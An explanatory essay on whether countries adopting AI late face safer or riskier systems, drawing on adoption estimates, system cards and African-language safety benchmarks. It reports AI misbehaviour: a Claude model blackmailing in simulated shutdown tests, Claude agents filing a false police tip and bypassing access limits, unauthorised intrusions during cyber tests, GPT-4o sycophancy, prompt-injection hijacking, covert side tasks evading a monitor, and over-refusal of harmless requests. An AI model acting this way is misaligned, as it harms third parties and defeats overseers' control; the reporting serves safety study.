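# Do countries that adopt advanced AI late face safer or riskier systems than early adopters?

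## What does it mean for a country to adopt AI late?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread quickly but unevenly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate, most working-age people in the United Arab Emirates now use it, compared with fewer than one in ten in Kenya. Developers release new models every few months, so a country where AI becomes common in 2028 will start with different systems than one where it became common in 2024.

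Countries that adopt AI late can skip the worst of the early models and copy safety practices that others worked out by trial and error. But their people may get systems that nobody tested properly in their languages or hospitals, and their regulators may lack the staff to notice when something goes wrong.

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the best available at the time, and the agents built on them. Developers train a general-purpose model on huge amounts of text, images and code so that it can answer questions, translate, write software and do many other tasks. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, that can carry out a series of steps by itself. By this definition, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, was advanced AI in 2022 but no longer is.

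A late adopter is a country where advanced AI comes into widespread use later than in most others, and an early adopter is one where this happens sooner. The adoption lag is how long after early adopters a late adopter reaches a given level of use.

A country's protection against harm from AI comes partly from developers' safeguards and partly from its own oversight. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. For example, they can make a chatbot refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Oversight consists of the laws, regulators, courts, auditors and journalists able to detect harm from AI and force a correction, as when a health ministry pulls a faulty symptom checker out of its clinics. Safeguards can in principle travel abroad with the model, but each country has to build most of its own oversight.

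### Who is early and who is late

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of who uses AI, covering 147 economies. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, ahead of Singapore at 63.4%, and the United States ranked 21st at 31.3%. The news site iAfrica reported figures from the same data for South Africa (23.1%, the highest share in Africa), Nigeria (10.1%) and Kenya (8.7%).

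Microsoft published a newer edition on September 21, 2026, with figures for the second quarter. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) that AI adoption among working-age people was 28.8% in the Global North, 16.2% in the Global South and 33.0% in the United States, which stayed in 21st place. The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ put the United Arab Emirates at 73.3% in *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026).

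| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

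Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening. In percentage points, it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the South's rate barely changed as a proportion of the North's, going from 57% to 56% over the same period.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the adoption lag. The South gained about three percentage points in a year. At that pace, it would reach 22.9%, the North's level in the first half of 2025, in the second half of 2028, a lag of a little over three years. This is only a rough estimate because technologies rarely spread at a steady pace. Still, three years is a long time in AI. OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 in two and a half.

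How far can anyone trust these numbers? Comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States, so Microsoft works from telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which multiplies three quantities:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (adjustment for phones)

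For the first quantity, the researchers count visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and exclude anyone with under 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. Where unusually many people opt out, as in parts of Europe, they blend the country's figure with the global average. For the second, they divide the number of Windows machines by Windows' market share, compare the result with the working-age population, and rescale it so that no country falls below 0.1. They then adjust for phone use with each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. This assumes that people use phones for AI about as often as for the rest of the web, which the researchers admit is hard to check. They also subtract an estimate of the number of people who use AI on both phones and desktops.

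Each of these steps is least reliable in countries with few computers, which are mostly the late adopters. Nigeria had too little telemetry for its own estimate in the 2025 paper, so Misra and colleagues gave it a regional average of 8.7%, the same figure they gave eleven other West African countries. Kenya's figure, 7.8% at the time, came from Kenyan data. Yet *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares Microsoft's latest estimate for Kenya with a survey in which 97.5% of the country's online adults reported using an AI tool in the past month. Part of the difference arises because the survey covers only people who are online, and most working-age Kenyans are not. But Misra and colleagues put the share among Kenyans with internet access at only about 22%, so a large discrepancy remains. Microsoft's estimates are good enough to distinguish the Emirates from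 Kenya, but I would not rely on them to rank Kenya against Nigeria.

### Late is not the same as poor

Richer countries tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per head and AI use, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both.

The exceptions are large, though, and include the United States. American companies developed most of the leading models, and Americans generated over 70% of ChatGPT's traffic when it launched, but twenty countries have since overtaken the United States in the share of people using AI. Jordan's income per head is about $4,500, less than a seventh of Japan's, yet its user share in the 2025 paper was 25.4%, within a point of the American share and well above Japan's 16.7%.

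Japan was late for reasons other than poverty, and language was probably one of them. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and about 50% in Japanese on a widely used test of general knowledge. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese, slightly above its English score. Use in Japan rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, but the country still ranked only 48th. Microsoft links the rise to the better models but notes that national policies were coming into effect over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to language.

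Language may hold back poorer countries too. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption where low-resource languages dominate, even after adjusting for income and internet access. These languages have little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak them. The report's examples were Malawi and Laos, but Laos is the better example because the 2025 paper had only a regional average for Malawi.

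Adopting AI late poses different risks in Japan than in Malawi, because Japan has well-funded regulators and hospitals, and a market that developers want to serve. If late adopters as a group turn out to suffer more harm from AI, their poverty could be the whole explanation, in which case adopting it earlier would not have helped them.

### First access and depth of use

Even countries that adopt AI late are adopting it early by historical standards. The World Bank estimates in its *World Development Report 2026* that about 80 years passed between the first use of the steam engine in high-income countries and its wide adoption in lower-income ones. The lag was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries made up half of its traffic.

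The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly AI has spread. The lags for older technologies run until wide adoption, whereas the ChatGPT figure is a share of website traffic. Middle-income countries have about three quarters of the world's people, so they can produce much of that traffic even if a small share of their people use ChatGPT. The comparison also leaves out the poorest countries. When the World Bank looked at users instead of traffic, it found that by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, against 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

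Misra and colleagues estimated that in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, among those with usable data, 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, 12% of all working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did. The researchers conclude that demand already exists and that the main barrier is access.

Both results concern internet users, so they are hard to reconcile. The World Bank's figures cover only ChatGPT, so they miss people who use something else. Misra and colleagues extrapolate from Windows users to everyone online, but Zambians who own Windows computers are probably richer and better educated than the typical Zambian with a phone. The second problem seems worse to me, which is a reason to take the gap in the World Bank's figures seriously.

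Neither result shows much about what people do with AI once they have it. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay and a bank that lets an agent approve loans both count as users, but the bank can do far more damage. The World Bank found that the gaps between countries in firms' AI adoption are wider for more complex kinds of adoption. So a country can nearly match early adopters in its use of chatbots but be years behind in its use of agents, and it will face the risks of each at a different time.

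Lags can also shrink suddenly, so a government that expects several years to prepare may have less time. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age people using AI in China rose from 8% to 20% within months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched a cheap and capable model in January 2025, although their data for China are incomplete.

### Safer than whom?

"Are late adopters safer?" covers several questions, and the answer depends first on when the countries are compared. A same-stage comparison is between a late adopter when it takes up AI and an early adopter when it did so. A same-date comparison is between the two countries at one moment, when both can in principle use the newest models.

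A late adopter can look safer or riskier depending on whether it is compared with an early adopter at the same stage of adoption or on the same date. Suppose that people in one country began asking chatbots medical questions in 2023, when 10 in every 1,000 answers were dangerous, and that better models had cut this to 1 in 1,000 by 2026. A second country starts in 2026 with the same better models, but in a language that developers tested less, and 4 in every 1,000 answers are dangerous. The second country is safer than the first was when it started, but less safe than the first is in 2026.

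Both answers are correct. People in the late country can use the same-stage comparison to see whether the delay spared them any harm, and the same-date comparison to see whether they are getting the protection that others already have. The same-date comparison is usually more useful to a health minister deciding what to demand from a supplier.

A late adopter can have a lower risk per use than an early adopter but more total harm. Suppose people in the early country asked a million medical questions in 2023 and 1% of the answers were dangerous, while people in the late country ask five million in 2026 and 0.4% are dangerous. The early country then had 10,000 dangerous answers in its first year, and the late country has 20,000. AI can spread so fast in a late-adopting country that use becomes heavy before anyone has built enough oversight. The comparison should also include what happens without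 AI. A chatbot that is dangerously wrong 4 times in 1,000 may still be better than no doctor at all, so waiting is better only if the harm it avoids outweighs the help people go without.

Finally, lateness is distinct from the poverty and weak institutions that often come with it. In the example, thin testing in the local language, not the late start, caused the 4 dangerous answers. The country would have had that problem in 2023 as well, probably in a worse form. Isolating the effect of timing requires comparing countries that are similar in most respects except when they adopted AI. Jordan and Indonesia, for instance, have similar incomes per head, but in the 2025 paper Jordan's user share was more than twice Indonesia's. Even that pair differs in language and government, and clean comparisons are rare. Most evidence on AI safety compares languages, models or places rather than adoption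 dates.

Late adopters can differ from early adopters in four ways. The first is the model generation, meaning the release, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.2, that people have when they start. The second is the language and setting. A model that its developer tested in English, on questions from American clinics, may behave differently in Hausa in a rural health post. The third is the product. A free or cheap version, or a model that a local firm has downloaded and altered, may not have the same safeguards as the developer's best paid service, so it matters how much of Africa's AI use goes to DeepSeek. The fourth is oversight, which determines whether anyone notices a harmful system and can make its supplier fix it.

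## What safety do followers inherit from the countries that went first?

The best argument for adopting AI late is that the models improve. Suppose a company in Accra had built a customer-service agent in late 2025 on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the American developer Anthropic. A thief could have hidden an instruction in an email, such as to forward customers' private messages, and the agent might have obeyed it. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. In one standard test, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, which came out a year later.

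Anthropic (2026) published these figures on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety tests, along with others that point the same way:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Legitimate security requests fulfilled | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Harmful tasks refused when the model controls a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% |
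| Prompt injections that succeed within 15 tries | 83.2% | 7.1% |
| Single attacks that succeed in coding tasks, by an automated attacker trained against Claude | 58% | under 0.1% |

A company in Accra that starts with Haiku 5.5 gets all of this without paying for the research, even if no Ghanaian regulator requires it.

### How early failures turn into safeguards

Rare failures tend to escape testing and show up once millions of people use a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 messages. A developer who tries 10,000 test messages before release has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each sent one message a week, the same fault would appear about 5,000 times a week.

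Someone then has to notice the fault and report it. Users complain, journalists investigate, and developers search their own records. The developer can often patch the fault within hours by changing the model's instructions or adding a filter, but a lasting correction usually means training the next model differently. To keep the fault from coming back, the developer also has to write a test for it and run that test on every later model. Other companies can copy the test, standards bodies can write it down, and engineers keep running it when they change jobs.

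Followers benefit most when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can then replace a faulty model for users in every country within a day. The developer cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers have corrected some faults this way. In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it learned from emails that it was about to be shut down. The Jerusalem Post reported that the model resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. Starting with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's models stopped doing this in these tests, so anyone who adopted Claude after that avoided the problem.

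### The flattering GPT-4o

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took three days to detect the problem and about five days in total to correct it.

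OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why it had released the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) that could have backed them up, and it relied on the favorable test results and user feedback.

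The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI thinks this probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Having many users helps expose a fault only if they recognise it as one.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. After the withdrawal, the company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users seem happy. It also published a detailed account. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement thin, compared this account to a good outage post-mortem, the report that engineers write after a service has failed.

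Other developers also test for sycophancy. For its recent models, Anthropic runs about 4,100 simulated sessions and scores eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and agreeing too readily. OpenAI's accident is not the only reason for such testing, since Anthropic's researchers were publishing on sycophancy years earlier. But anyone who first used ChatGPT in June 2025 had a model whose maker now checked for it. Kenyans who were already using ChatGPT in April received the faulty update, as Californians did, because it went out to all users.

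### The false murder tip

Anthropic took much longer to notice a failure of its own. On July 18, 2026, Haiku 4.5, which had stopped resorting to blackmail, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in the form as though it might know something about a killing.

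Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip, on September 28, and another nine to tell the police, on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them to look.

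Anthropic made the case public on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

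An earlier failure went unnoticed for even longer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 records of test sessions, but admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had missed a batch. Staff found that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

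The flattery took only days to detect because millions of people were reading the answers, but no one was watching when Haiku filled in the police form. As more AI work passes from chatbots to agents, more failures will probably happen unobserved, and finding them will depend on how carefully developers search their own records. Incident-reporting laws can speed up disclosure only after someone has found the failure.

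These incidents have nonetheless begun to change practice:

- Anthropic cut off live internet access for Claude in all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains the model.
- The company's behavioural audits now track conduct linked to the recent incidents, including those at other developers. In a separate test of whether models break out of their assigned computer environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, all of which Anthropic rated as low severity.
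- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used to leave the internet switched on as standard in its cybersecurity tests. It stopped after Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts.
- Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed some releases, paused some training and given some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

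Regulators in late-adopting countries can read about much of this for free. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged the July cases in its public incident monitor as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), though an AI wrote the summary.

### What Veblen and Gerschenkron assumed

The idea that latecomers profit from others' mistakes is more than a century old. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) that Britain was at a disadvantage because it had industrialised first. Its railways still had old tracks, stations and small wagons, and no company could switch to bigger wagons unless everyone else rebuilt too. Germany adopted Britain's machine technology without the outdated equipment.

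The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron took the argument further in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that the further behind a country was, the more inventions it could borrow and the faster it could grow once it started industrializing. But borrowing required institutions to supply capital and direction, which British industry had built up gradually. In Germany large banks supplied them, and in Russia the state had to.

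Both men were writing about production. Their argument applies to safety only if the pioneers noticed their failures and wrote them down, and if a lesson learned in Philadelphia also holds in Accra. If a fault appears only in Twi, a Ghanaian language, no amount of use in English will reveal it. The follower also needs people who can use the lesson, as Gerschenkron's emphasis on banks and the state suggests. A country can benefit from a fix already built into a hosted model with little effort of its own, but a published report on how to supervise agents doesn't help a ministry that has nobody to read it.

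Their argument also depends on the pioneers being stuck with old equipment, and AI users mostly aren't. A hospital in Boston can switch to the newest model on the same day as a hospital in Accra, though software and contracts built around its old model may delay it. Veblen's advantage therefore shows up mainly in the same-stage comparison. The Accra hospital starts with a better model than the Boston hospital started with, but not a better one than the Boston hospital has now.

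Finally, Germany borrowed machines that the British had already run for years. But a country that adopts AI in 2028 will probably get models released that year, while the early adopters' experience will be with older models. That experience will protect later adopters only if safety carries over from one model to the next.

### Do newer models refuse more harmful requests?

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document of test results. The tests change from card to card, so the fairest comparison is between models that one card tests side by side. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, does this for four public models. It gives the share of harmful requests that each handled safely. Subtracting from 100 gives the harmful-response rate, the share that the model fulfilled at least in part:

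| Model, in order of release | Harmful-response rate with no added instructions | Harmful-response rate on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

The first column shows results for the model as software companies receive it to build into their products, before they add instructions or filters. The second shows results for the model on Anthropic's website, where it follows the company's safety instructions.

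Without those instructions, each release did slightly worse than the one before, and Fable 5.1 did clearly worse. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and some public-health workers would call this answer good advice. Fable 5 also refused almost no harmless requests (0.01%) but had a lower harmful-response rate, so Fable 5.1 did not simply become more willing to answer everything.

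The safety instructions on claude.ai cut Fable 5.1's rate by more than 90%. A follower country inherits that protection if its people use claude.ai, but a local firm that builds its own health app on the same model has to write equivalent instructions itself.

The results pool seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian), so they do not show the trend for English alone. They also leave out African languages such as Hausa and Swahili, in which newer generations have improved too.

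Other system cards suggest that refusals have levelled off. Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a harmful-response rate of about 2.2%, 1.4 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, according to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of its system card.

The regression is sharper when models act as agents. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks when it had control of a computer, but Opus 5.5, released two months later, refused only 79.5%. The two figures come from different documents, and Anthropic may have adjusted the test in between. But Mythos 5.1's score differed by less than two points between the same documents, so an adjustment probably explains little of the fall.

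Resistance to attack has improved much more consistently. An automated attacker trying to hijack models that were operating a computer succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against Fable 5, 0.18% against Opus 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. Followers can therefore count on inheriting better defences against hackers, but not a model that is better at refusing malicious users. All of these figures come from one developer's tests of its own models.

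In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting in unintended ways, from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents had made it less certain. The company had learned that its earlier estimate was too confident, though the models had not necessarily become more dangerous that month.

### Will developers hold back a worse model?

If a developer's tests show that its next model is more deceptive than the current one and the company holds it back, no country receives it. Followers therefore depend on a company's willingness to delay a product it has already paid to develop.

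Anthropic released Fable 5.1 despite its weaker results on harmful requests, noting that the instructions on claude.ai largely made up for them. In September 2026, Axios observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

### Fewer failures can still mean more harm

A model can fail less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because the harm to expect from each request depends on two things:

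expected harm per request = chance of failure × harm done by a failure

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice 5 times in 1,000, at an average cost of $10. Its successor, an agent that can move money, fails once in 1,000 times, but each failure costs $1,000. Although the agent fails less often, its expected harm is $1 per request, compared with 5 cents for the chatbot. A person may also catch bad advice before acting on it, while an agent may make a wrong payment before anyone can check it.

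Developers' own tests suggest that the harm a failure could do is growing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in fields such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage, so it passes some risky queries to an older, weaker model. The company also tests versions with less safety training to see what they could do if the safeguards failed. In a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 points out of 32, compared with 24 for Mythos 5. The finished models refuse such tasks, so these scores matter only when a refusal fails.

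More capable models can also be harder to catch doing harm. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly complete a harmful side task while watched by an automated monitor that couldn't read their written reasoning. On one such test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and the much more capable Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Both almost always failed when the monitor could read their reasoning, as Anthropic's monitors normally can.

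### How much time there is to learn

At the pace of adoption in 2025 and 2026, the Global South is a little over three years behind the Global North in the share of people using AI. That is plenty of time to learn from other countries' experience with early chatbots. But developers often release a new model in many countries at once. A ministry that gives an agent access to its payment system in the month the agent is released has no earlier adopters to learn from, even if the rest of the country adopted AI late.

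Waiting a few months would help with some faults but not others. A country that waited three months would have heard about GPT-4o's flattery and Haiku's false tip, which became public after 83 days. It would not have heard about the January break-in, which Anthropic took about seven months to find. By then Anthropic had also released Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, each of which could have had undiscovered faults.

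A cautious ministry could choose a year-old model whose weaknesses are well known. In October 2026, that model might have been Haiku 4.5, which attackers given 15 tries could hijack 83.2% of the time.

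## Are models less safe in the languages that late adopters speak?

In 2023 Zheng Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages such as Zulu and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 complied up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in languages with plenty of digital text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a 2024 finding that people were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

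A language gap is a difference in a model's safety between English and another language. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gap is now small in some of the best models. But a cheap model can still be far less safe in Yoruba than in English, and even good models misunderstand questions more often in Yoruba.

### Sixteen models in African languages

The most detailed recent measurements cover seven languages with more than 10 million speakers each: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a public set of 100 harmful English requests on subjects such as fraud, hacking and harassment, translated them by machine, and paid native speakers to correct the translations. They also adapted the 100 requests to African settings. For example, a request for help with cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national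 school exams. Finally, they added 343 new requests written by people in Nigeria.

The researchers sent each request to the models without any trick to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded each answer as a refusal, a harmful response or an off-target response. A harmful response substantially fulfils the request, and an off-target response neither refuses nor fulfils it, usually because the model being tested did not understand the request.

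| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
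| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1% | 21.9% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of all 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The African figures average six languages, because some of the Xhosa results are missing.

On average, models gave harmful responses only slightly more often in African languages than in English. The rate was higher for ten of the models and lower for six. Refusals changed much more, falling from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in African languages, while off-target responses more than tripled.

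A Nigerian who starts with GPT-5.2 in Hausa or Yoruba gets a much safer system than an American who started with GPT-3.5 in 2022, because GPT-5.2's harmful-response rate in African languages is less than a quarter of GPT-3.5's in English. But the Nigerian still faces more risk than an American using GPT-5.2, whose harmful-response rate is 9.3% in African languages and 5.8% in English.

The choice of model makes a bigger difference than the choice of language. Opus 4.8 gave fewer harmful responses in African languages than Haiku 4.5 did in English. In African languages, Haiku 4.5 did almost as badly as GPT-3.5 did in English, although Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 three years after GPT-3.5 came out. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 matters most if late adopters tend to use cheap models like Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, is not among the 16 models.

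Each set has only 100 requests, so small gaps between languages could be due to chance. That may be true of GPT-5.2, which gave harmful responses to 8% of the translated requests in Yoruba (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%) and 1% in English (0% to 3%). Haiku 4.5's gap is too wide to be due to chance. It gave harmful responses to 58% of the same requests in Yoruba (48% to 68%) and 2% in English (0% to 5%).

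Models handled Swahili, which has the most digital text of the seven languages, most consistently. Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba have the least, and they drew the most off-target responses among the languages written in Latin letters. Amharic has about as much text as Hausa, but models misunderstood it far more often. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is its Ge'ez script, which models split into many more tokens (the chunks in which they read text) than Latin script.

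### Why an off-target response is not a safe one

GPT-3.5 gave harmful responses slightly less often in African languages such as Hausa than in English, because it often misunderstood the requests. It refused 17.8% of requests in the African languages, compared with 56.3% in English.

That kind of protection can disappear when the model improves. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave off-target responses to 50.1% of the locally written requests in Amharic. Grok 4.3 cut this to 27.4%. Most of the drop was offset by more refusals, which rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, but harmful responses also rose, from 13.1% to 18.4%. A regulator who looked only at the rate of harmful responses would have thought Amharic was one of Grok 3's safest languages.

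Off-target responses also hurt people who mean no harm. Suppose a mother asks in Yoruba whether two medicines are safe together and gets a description of what each one is for. She may take this as a yes. Akinode and colleagues tested models on 100 harmless requests. Haiku 4.5 gave off-target responses to 12% of them in English and 46% in Yoruba, and Opus 4.8 did so for 16% and 39%.

These harmless requests are harder than everyday questions because they are worded like harmful ones. One, for example, is about how to get an edge in online exams. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the harmless requests in English, so its low harmful-response rate comes partly from refusing too much.

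Akinode and colleagues recommend looking at harmful and off-target responses together. By that measure, GPT-5.2 failed on 9.3% of the harmful requests in English and 16.9% in African languages. Haiku 4.5 failed on 18.9% in English and 56.6% in African languages. Opus 4.8's rates were nearly the same, at 19.3% and 20.1%, so a wide language gap is not inevitable.

### Requests that people wrote in Nigeria

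The locally written requests cover topics an American test would probably miss, such as mob justice and scams that use mobile money or pensions. Native speakers then changed the names of places and institutions to suit each language. The following table compares the translated and locally written requests, averaged over the same six African languages.

| Harmful-response rate | Translated, English | Translated, African languages | Locally written, English | Locally written, African languages |
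|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 15.7% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 32.0% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 19.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 19.8% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% | 18.0% | 22.2% | 18.5% |

In English, all six models handled the standard requests almost perfectly but did much worse on the Nigerian ones. The standard set is public and widely used, so developers may have trained their models on similar requests, but they are less likely to have trained them on requests about pension scams in Nigeria.

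The locally written requests therefore exposed more failures without widening the language gap. For most of these models, the gap shrank or reversed because they also did worse in English. Many people in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana use AI in English, and they can't assume that a model that scores well on an American test will protect them equally well at home. Opus 4.8 did better in African languages than in English on these requests. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because it refused 71% of them in the African languages and 70% in English.

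The researchers dropped any locally written request that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. The remaining requests are relatively hard for GPT-5.2, which inflates its rate compared with other models'. The filter probably also made the local requests harder for every model, so the table exaggerates the difference between translated and local requests.

However, the 100 adapted requests did not go through the filter, and they show a similar pattern. Adapting the standard requests to African settings raised GPT-5.2's rate from 1% to 7% in English and from 3.2% to 11.8% in the African languages. The adapted versions are longer and more specific than the originals, so even this comparison is not exact.

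### How far to trust an automated grader

GPT-4.1 graded tens of thousands of answers, many in languages it may not read well. To check its grades, Akinode and colleagues hired three native speakers for each of six languages to label answers from five models to the same 50 requests. The majority label counted as correct.

The grader agreed with the majority on 79.8% of answers in Swahili, 60.6% in Yoruba and 57.0% in Amharic. Picking one of the three labels at random would give about 33% agreement. Newer graders also often disagreed with people. Claude Opus 5 agreed slightly more often than GPT-4.1 in Amharic (60.1%) but less often in Swahili (72.0%).

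The grader could have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers judged 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers to the 50 requests harmful, while the grader judged 9.3% harmful on the full set. For GPT-4o, the figures were 47.0% and 23.5%. The native speakers' rate was higher for all five models. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, so the grader did not necessarily miss more than half of the harmful answers. Still, the rates in the tables above are more likely to be too low than too high.

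Nobody hired people to label the English answers. Human labels might have raised the English rate too, so it is unclear how wide the language gap would be if people had labeled the answers in every language.

People also find some of these answers hard to judge. In Amharic, the three native speakers each gave a different label to 36 of 250 answers, compared with 4 of 250 in Igbo. An answer can be so garbled that it is hard to tell whether the model refused, complied or misunderstood.

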